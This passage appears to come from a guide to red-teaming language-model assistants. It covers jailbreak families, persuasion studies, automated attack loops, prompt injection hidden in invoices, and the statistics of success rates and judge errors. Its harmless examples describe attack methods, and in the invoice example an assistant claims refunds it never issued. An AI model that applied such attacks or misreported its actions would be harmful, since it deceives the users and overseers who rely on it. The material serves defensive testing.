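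Text is also harder than images to attack by calculation. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel value. They have to replace it with another word, which may change the whole answer or nothing at all. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that simple algorithms broke image defences far more effectively than any person could, while skilled people still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. So a jailbreak test needs some testers who are good at talking, whether or not they can program.

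### The main families of attack

A harmless example shows how the families differ. Suppose a developer has told an assistant never to insult users, and a user wants it to call them a jerk.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority or identity | Who seems to be asking | The user mentions that a famous AI developer promised the assistant would help |
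| Gradual commitment | What the model has already agreed to | The user asks for a milder insult first |
| Reframing | What the answer seems to be for | The user wants a line for a quarrel in a play |
| Pressure | The apparent cost of refusing | The user has only a minute left |
| Splitting | How much any one message reveals | The user asks for the word a letter at a time |
| Disguise | The form of the words | The user writes in Morse code or a less common language |
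| Posing as the system | Where the text seems to come from | The user's message imitates the developer's standing instructions |

Attackers often combine these techniques. For example, the customer who wanted a false burglary story presented it as fiction and built it up over several messages.

### Experiments on persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these tactics on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations that asked either for the same insult or for instructions for making a restricted substance. The study used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers, and compared a persuasive version of each message with a control. To test authority, for instance, the persuasive version cited a world-famous AI developer and the control cited a man with no knowledge of AI. The model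 complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used persuasion.

A larger and stricter follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason in writing before they answered. It used requests about six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

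| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Regulated substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity (a claim of shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
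| Liking (praise) | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |

The ranking of the principles means little, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how the researchers worded the message. In 2026, even the control figures ranged from 19% to 57% for the same six substances, so neutral differences in wording mattered more than most of the principles did. The researchers had also chosen substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. Persuasion can have the most effect on such requests, and it might achieve nothing against a request that a model refuses every time.

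Results on larger and newer models are mixed. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a different technique on nine models. The tester asks for too much, gets a refusal, and then asks for a smaller version. Each of the 60 smaller requests was for an opinion that models often avoid giving, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves some criticism. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 sol. It also fell for Haiku 4.5, from 29.8% to 13.8%, although persuasion had worked on that model in the earlier experiment.

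The gains disappeared when Jordan tested requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to comply, and Opus 5 became less willing.

Jordan's study also shows that the choice of control can reverse a technique's apparent effect. Starting the conversation with a harmless question and answer lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points on average, and to 0.3% on Haiku 4.5. A tester who used that condition as the baseline would have reported a success on Haiku 4.5, even though the technique more than halved compliance compared with asking directly.

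Persuasion still works on some recent models, but a tactic that succeeds on one may backfire on another. When the hosting company changes the model, the insurer's team should therefore retry even the families of tactics that failed last time.

Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works. Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn to respond to it from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that training on human ratings then rewards agreeable answers. Reasoning didn't remove the effect, though the models sometimes identified the tactic and wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Research that Jordan reviews suggests another possible explanation. Inside a model, the signal that controls refusal seems to be separate from the signal for harm, and rephrasing a request can change the first while the content stays the same.

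### The automated loop

A tester might write a few dozen messages in a morning. To try thousands, the team can use one model to attack another. If the goal is to get the target model to write a false account of a burglary that a claims handler would accept, the attack runs in a loop, as follows.

1. The team gives an attacker model the goal, the success rule and a description of the assistant.
2. The attacker model writes a message, or several different ones.
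3. The target, a copy of the insurer's assistant, replies.
4. A judge model compares the reply with the success rule and returns a score with its reasons.
5. The attacker model reads the reply, the score and the reasons, and writes a revised message.

The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

The score should have more than two values. If the judge can answer only yes or no, a near miss gets the same score as a flat refusal, and the attacker model can only guess at how to revise its attempt. In one of their automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues had a judge score each attempt from 1 to 10. But in another, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score wasn't evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand, and the insurer's team should do the same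 before it reports one.

### Choosing the next test: CART

This loop improves an attack on a goal that somebody has already picked. A team that can run 1,000 tests also has to decide how to divide them among a dozen kinds of failure. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft Research that uses the results so far to make that decision. Its attacker model is called the Challenger.

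CART first tests every category of risk once. After that it keeps a count for each category of the tests run, *n*, and the failures found, *f*. Before most tests it draws a random number for each category from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\;n-f+1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. The distribution describes which failure rates are plausible given the results. Suppose the assistant has failed 3 of 10 tests about false claims, none of 20 about other customers' data, and none of the single test about refunds. The draws for false claims and for refunds both average 0.33, but those for refunds vary much more, because one test is little evidence. The draws for customers' data average about 0.05. The program will therefore spend most of its next tests on false claims and refunds, and only occasionally go back to customers' data.

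Every fourth test starts from a stored case, such as a prompt from a public benchmark. The Challenger also has to vary features such as the language, the format and the role it plays, so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful trick. In one run of 99 tests, the opening round of 12 found no weakness, and the thirteenth test found one. Of the 87 tests after the opening round, 58 were in the two weakest categories.

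Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sends the stored prompts unchanged, on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CART found a higher failure rate in every comparison they could make. The gap was widest for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. CART found a substantial number of failures in every agent, while replay found almost none.

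They examined one target, Kimi K2.6, more closely, using each of the seven models as Challenger and as judge. Replay gave failure rates of 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge, while CART gave rates of 8% to 77%. CART's rate averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and 13% with Gemini, so a weak attacker model can evidently make a target look safe. The choice of judge mattered less on average, but GPT-5.5's attacks still produced a failure rate of 28% with Claude as judge and 77% with Gemini. Both rates had settled to within about 1.5 percentage points by the end of the run despite being 49 points apart, so a stable rate can still be inaccurate.

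Zhang and colleagues say these rates don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the program returns to places where it has already found failures. They give no confidence intervals. Many of the failures weren't jailbreaks, because CART also tests for invented facts and needless refusals. On the benchmarks of harmful requests, direct jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates.

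The comparison with stored prompts also can't separate two effects, because CART both uses a capable model to rewrite prompts and learns from earlier results. A control with random rewriting and no learning would have separated them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest such a study. Whichever effect matters more, a clean result from a downloaded list of jailbreaks is weak evidence that the insurer's assistant is safe.

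### One message or a whole conversation

Many benchmarks send one message and score one reply, but real attackers can respond to a refusal. Figures from Cisco, which sells AI security products, suggest how much that matters. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models for the company, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks within longer conversations. The rates below are for seven of those models.

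| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite was the hardest of the 15 models to break in conversation, but a buyer who saw only the first column would choose GPT-5.4 over it. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight models. The two Grok rows show the same model with one setting changed, so the insurer should ask the hosting company which settings its assistant uses and test with those.

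Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Role-play, the most successful of the five conversational strategies, worked 30% of the time across all the models, and gradual escalation worked 20%. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, and its researchers picked many prompts because they were difficult. They also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. The two columns come from different sets of attacks, so conversation length can't explain the whole gap between them.

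Longer conversations can also work against the attacker. Jordan cites a study in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% when the model's first reply had been a refusal. The study was observational, and models may refuse harder requests more often from the start, which could explain the lower rate. Still, an attacker who meets a refusal can open a new chat. The insurer's testers should be free to do the same, and they should record how many new chats each success took.

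### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many defences against these attacks, often with near-perfect test results. Nasr and colleagues, including two researchers from the 2020 study that broke 13 image defences, tested 12 published defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

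Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks got past them, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training a model on known attacks worked no better. Against one such defence, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Attacks on a defence that relied on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

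These results show that the defences can fail, but not how hard they are to beat. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence works at all. Some defences did slow the attack on GPT-5 Mini. Within a limit of 800 queries, the automated search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and 47% with one of the prompt-wording defences. The researchers expect that a higher query limit would close that gap. Two of the filters also each cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

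If a supplier offers the insurer a filter that "blocks 99% of jailbreaks", the team should ask who designed the attacks used to test it, as it would for a photo classifier. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, a group that includes the insurer's curious customer.

### People, programs and competitions

The same study compared human attackers with an automated search. More than 500 people entered an online competition with a first prize of $8,000. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

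That comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. A small company without a crowd of testers might therefore get about as much from a good program as from one dedicated tester. It should use both if it can, because their attacks will probably differ.

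Competitions have become a regular source of new attacks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest focused on prompt injection against agents. Contestants worked in simulated environments, which Gray Swan and outside testers had already tried to escape. The rules required a person to direct every agent and barred anyone who ignored an agent's misbehavior.

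Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, led the early studies of model inversion. He told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work.

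Good testers can still come from unexpected backgrounds. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The insurer might find its best testers in the claims department, where staff hear false stories as part of their job.

A company can also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. Contests produce many attacks on one target in a few weeks, whereas a bounty can bring in a new technique at any time. Attacks from either source belong in the regression suite once the team has confirmed that they work on its own system.

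### Testing the layers together

A message to the assistant has to get past several safeguards. A filter checks it first. The model, which has been trained to refuse some requests, may then decline to answer. Another filter checks the reply. Account monitoring then looks for patterns across many conversations, such as repeated refusals on the same account.

Testing the model and its output filter separately and multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how many attacks get through both, because the two layers often don't fail independently. Suppose the model complies with 10% of attacks, and the filter misses 10% of the plain harmful text its developers tested it on. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10 of every 1,000 attacks will get through. But the attacks that work on the model tend to be well disguised, and the replies they produce may be disguised as well. Of the 100 harmful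 replies, the filter might miss 60, six times the estimate. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks kept working even against several filters combined.

When the team attacks the complete system, it should log which layer stopped each attack. If the output filter stops nearly all of them, a single update to that filter could leave the insurer exposed to those attacks.

Monitoring needs a separate test, because a tester with one login and 30 messages may never trigger it. The team can imitate the criminal group, with 200 logins and thousands of messages, and measure how long it takes for an alarm to go off and for somebody to act on it. If the system blocks a tester's account halfway through an attack, the team should record a success for the defence. Asking for the account to be unblocked and then counting the eventual jailbreak would understate the protection.

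### How much effort a jailbreak takes

No known safeguard stops every attack, so the effort an attack requires is often more informative than whether one exists. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The UK government said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave the two times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

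At that point the institute had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. (In July 2026, two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, withstood the organisation's attacks.) The progress was also uneven. Davies reported that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to break, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. Davies attributed the progress to engineering work on safeguards.

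Developers have good reason to put that work into the worst dangers first. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models over fears that users could coax them into revealing software flaws. Insurance fraud is unlikely to be near the top of a hosting company's list, so the insurer can't assume that a model with strong safeguards against biological weapons will also refuse to write a false burglary story. Similarly, Srivastava and colleagues argue that a success rate for a bank's chatbot can mislead if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking, and they propose reporting the results for relevant and irrelevant prompts separately.

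### When a third party deceives the assistant

A prompt injection, like the one in the garage's invoice, turns the assistant against a user who has done nothing wrong. The closest human equivalent is a clerk who wants to help a customer but acts on a forged memo from someone who is neither the customer nor the employer.

Hidden instructions are especially hard to filter because they needn't look harmful. "Issue a refund" is an ordinary phrase in an insurer's paperwork. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless documents.

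Some systems avoid the problem by having the model decide which tools it will use before it reads any outside material, so an instruction in an invoice can't add a refund to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. But many useful tasks don't fit this pattern. An assistant can't plan every step in advance if the customer asks it to read a letter and do whatever the letter requires.

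### Testing the assistant for an unauthorised refund

The insurer's team tests the refund tool against both the fraudster and the dishonest garage, with two devices that CART uses for agents. The first is a mock tool, which records each call and returns a fixed reply, so the assistant behaves as if it had paid but no money moves. The second is a canary, a planted item that no honest task would touch. The team plants an invented policy belonging to a customer who never contacts the insurer. If that policy number appears in the lookup log, someone has got the assistant to open another customer's record.

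For the injection tests, the team prepares scanned repair invoices containing text that a customer wouldn't notice and that requests a refund to an account the garage controls. The customer in each test asks only for a summary of the invoice. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Conversations | Refunds in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Customer is owed a refund and asks for it | 100 | 96 |
| Customer isn't owed one and asks plainly | 100 | 0 |
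| Published jailbreaks, one message each | 200 | 1 |
| Two testers, up to 40 messages each time | 60 | 9 |
| Automated loop | 300 | 21 |
| Ordinary invoice | 100 | 0 |
| Invoice with a known injection | 100 | 4 |
| Invoice with an injection adapted to this assistant | 100 | 23 |

The table includes the first row because an assistant that never paid anyone would pass all the other tests. The published jailbreaks worked once in 200 tries, which would have looked reassuring on its own. The testers succeeded in 15% of their conversations and the loop in 7%, but the loop found more successes in total and took much less of people's time. The garage in the insurer's attacker table lacks the skill to adapt an injection, but someone more skilled could sell it one.

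The testers' most reliable approach combined authority with commitment. Over several messages, they led the assistant to accept that a member of staff had already approved the refund and that only the payment remained. This worked in six of ten attempts. The team separately listed 14 other conversations in which the assistant said it had issued a refund but the log contained no call to the tool.

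The hosting company's filter stopped none of the successful attacks, because a polite conversation about a refund contains nothing the filter is designed to detect. Account monitoring, which counted messages and failed logins, raised no alarm when one login was used to collect 12 refunds in an afternoon. In all 27 successful invoice attacks, the money would have gone to a bank account that belonged to no customer. The refund tool could have compared the account number with the customer's record before paying, but nobody had programmed it to do so.

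## Measuring the results: success rates, judges and the cost of an attack

If a supplier tells the insurer that jailbreaks succeed against its assistant 3% of the time, the figure means little unless the supplier also says how many tries the attackers had, what they asked for, what counted as a success and who judged it. If the 3% came from 100 requests, adding 200 that the model always refuses would lower the rate to 1%. The rate might rise to 95% if the attackers could try each of the original requests 100 times instead of once.

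### From one try to many

If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
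| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

The insurer should read every success rate alongside its attacker table. If each message has a 0.1% chance of success, a curious customer who sends 30 messages has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The criminal group, which can send 100,000 queries a month, could expect about 100 successes in that time.

Researchers sometimes overlook the number of tries when they compare attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study of two jailbreak methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first drew 392 replies to each request and selected the most promising one, while the second drew only one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

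They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, researchers who propose a sophisticated attack should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

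### What a clean result rules out

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 failures and no successes, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For any large number of tries *n* without a success, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

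Even if testing shows that an attack succeeds at most 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 tries could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer's assistant refused all 100 customers who asked plainly for a refund they weren't owed, but the true success rate for such requests could still be as high as 3%. To show that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the team would need about 58,000 tries without a success, which an automated loop might manage but two testers could not.

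### Tries that are neither independent nor equal

The formula holds only if every try has the same chance and no try affects another. Real attacks don't meet either condition.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each comply on 3% of single tries across 100 requests. A complies 3% of the time on every request, while B always complies with three requests and never with the other 97. After 100 tries at each request, attackers will have succeeded on about 95 requests with A but only three with B. The team can tell the two apart only by running each request several times and recording its results separately.

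Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this difference in a single model. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

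Success rates differ as much between attackers as between requests. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, or about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had had a 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made 200 would have succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, and some people are much better at this, so the 2.8% average doesn't describe either experts or beginners.

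Tests also tend to resemble one another. A set of 300 tests might consist of ten jailbreak templates, each applied to 30 requests. If the model detects a template, the attack will probably fail in all 30 tests that use it. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 tests provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. When no attack has worked, the upper limit on the success rate then rises from 1% to nearly 7%. Such a clean result contains no information about *r*, so the team has to estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks worked.

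### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The payment log shows whether a refund test succeeded, but someone has to judge whether a false burglary story would convince a claims handler, and a model that judges thousands of replies will get some wrong. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failures it correctly rejects. As with membership tests, a low false-positive rate matters most when real successes are rare.

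The observed rate combines the successes the judge catches with the failures it wrongly accepts. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}-(1-\text{specificity})}$$

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity and reports a success rate of 5%. The true rate is then (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 23 succeeded, and the judge identified 21 of them. It also counted 29 of the 977 failures as successes, so more than half of the 50 reported successes were false positives.

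This correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were actually 98%, the true success rate would be 3.4%, and if it were 95%, the true rate would be zero. To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to review about 1,100 failed attempts. When a test produces only 50 apparent successes, reading all 50 is easier, along with a sample of the rejected replies to see what the judge missed.

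For its leaderboard of model safeguards, FAR.AI used a judge made up of three automated scorers, all of which had to approve a reply (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They scored whether the model had complied, whether the reply matched the request, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. To check the judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. Compared with their labels, the judge wrongly accepted 2.9% of failures and missed 28.5% of successes.

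Reviewers also rechecked the 84 replies on which people and the judge had disagreed. They did this without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. They didn't recheck the replies on which both had agreed, so the review could only raise the judge's measured agreement with the human labels.

A judge can also make different mistakes on different models, which distorts comparisons. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on the first system and miss successful attacks on the second. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend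 reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each type of attack.

### How apparent successes shrink on review

A large study of Anthropic's models shows how much a second review can change the results. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every flagged reply, and Franco counted a success only if at least four agreed.

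The table compares the rates before and after the review. The "flagged" column is calculated from Franco's counts. In a tree search, an attacker model develops the most promising of several messages. In repeated rewriting, the model revises a message after each refusal. The persuasion attack sends one message and doesn't adapt.

| Target | Attack | Flagged by the scorer | Confirmed by the panel |
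|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Tree search | 16% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Repeated rewriting | 49% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Persuasion | 5% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | Tree search | 8% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5 | Repeated rewriting | 16% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5 | Persuasion | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Going by the scorer alone, repeated rewriting looked three times as effective as tree search against Opus 4.8. After the review, tree search came out slightly ahead. (The rewriting attack covered only part of the list, so its rates are less certain.)

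One likely reason is that repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The rewriting attack allowed up to 96 messages per request and stopped at the first apparent success. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would accept at least one of 96 failures 62% of the time. Such a mistake also ends the search before it can reach a real success, so even the confirmed rate may be too low.

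The number of votes required matters too. These rates combine tree search and persuasion, the only two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 was the most robust model under every rule. The least robust was Opus 4.8 under the most lenient rule and Fable 5.1 under the stricter ones. When all five votes are required, the result depends mostly on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed only 20% of the flagged replies, while the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%.

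The panel read only flagged replies, so it couldn't recover successes the scorer missed. Nobody has checked its verdicts by hand on a large scale. In a small manual check, about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened like refusals and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that reads only the first few lines would mistake these for refusals.

Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from declining to engage.

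An attacker who gets no reply has still failed, though, so the insurer should judge its current risk by the rate over all attempts. The rate among answered attempts is only a rough guide to what might happen if an update made the model answer more requests, because the requests it already answers may be easier to exploit than the others.

### Scoring the request and the reply separately

The same reply can be a failure or good service, depending on what the user wanted. The insurer's assistant might give a customer a clear template for describing a burglary, which is useful if the customer's house has been burgled but assists fraud if the customer has just said that nothing was stolen.

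Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how their company, Scale AI, scores results when it tests models for help with hacking. Graders score how harmful the request is before they read the reply, so that a harmless reply doesn't make the request look innocent or a dangerous one make it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target. The two scores together determine the severity of the finding.

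Graders ignore cover stories and score the whole conversation, since an attacker may obtain a tool by asking for three pieces that each look harmless. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Scale AI's testers write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The insurer could do the same with questions ranging from how to report a burglary to how to fake one.

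Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. If the index counted only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

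The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement. The insurer can therefore reasonably use it to rule out a poor model, but not to find out whether a model will turn away honest customers or refuse to invent a burglary.

### What an attack costs

A success rate doesn't show how much work an attack takes. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, estimates that work in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

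The attacks covered 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team instead tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from a domain if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, then tested those that worked on at least half of them on all 72. A combination with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen 97% of the time, so the shortcut probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

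| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above roughly $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above roughly $14,000 |

The averages of $58 and $278 are the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens one combination at a time, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that works. This estimate, which also discounts near copies, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology,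 where the search found no universal jailbreaks for either model.

Without the quick screen, the cost rose to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. Assumptions about the attacker can therefore change the cost about tenfold, although the order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

Timm and colleagues calculated the figure of roughly $14,000 from a search that found no universal combinations. If none of 1,000 combinations is universal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 for the share that are. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 333 combinations on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a minimum average cost of $14,200.

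They write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this is a lower limit on the average cost, and a single attacker could spend less. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker has about one chance in four of finding a universal jailbreak in the first 100 combinations. They also give the same figure for every model and domain in which they found no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

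Finding no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than finding none in hacking, because the judge missed a third of the real successes in biology and only 11% in hacking. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would appear to work only 67% of the time, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be that even, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Filters also blocked most biology requests before they reached Grok 4.5 or Gemini, which is a more reassuring explanation for finding none.

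*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, warns that the dollar figures aren't market prices and assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak also doesn't certify a model as secure. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies can work better against the strongest safeguards, but the tests used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

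In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a Grok 4.5 jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks was universal in biology. The announcement overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from the model in every domain.

The cost per attempt also depends on what the developer charges for tokens. If a company halved its prices, its model would appear half as expensive to break, even though its safeguards hadn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how much expert time an attack takes. This doesn't depend on token prices and includes the time spent thinking about the attack, but it varies with the experts who do the work. Davies reported that, by this measure, models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

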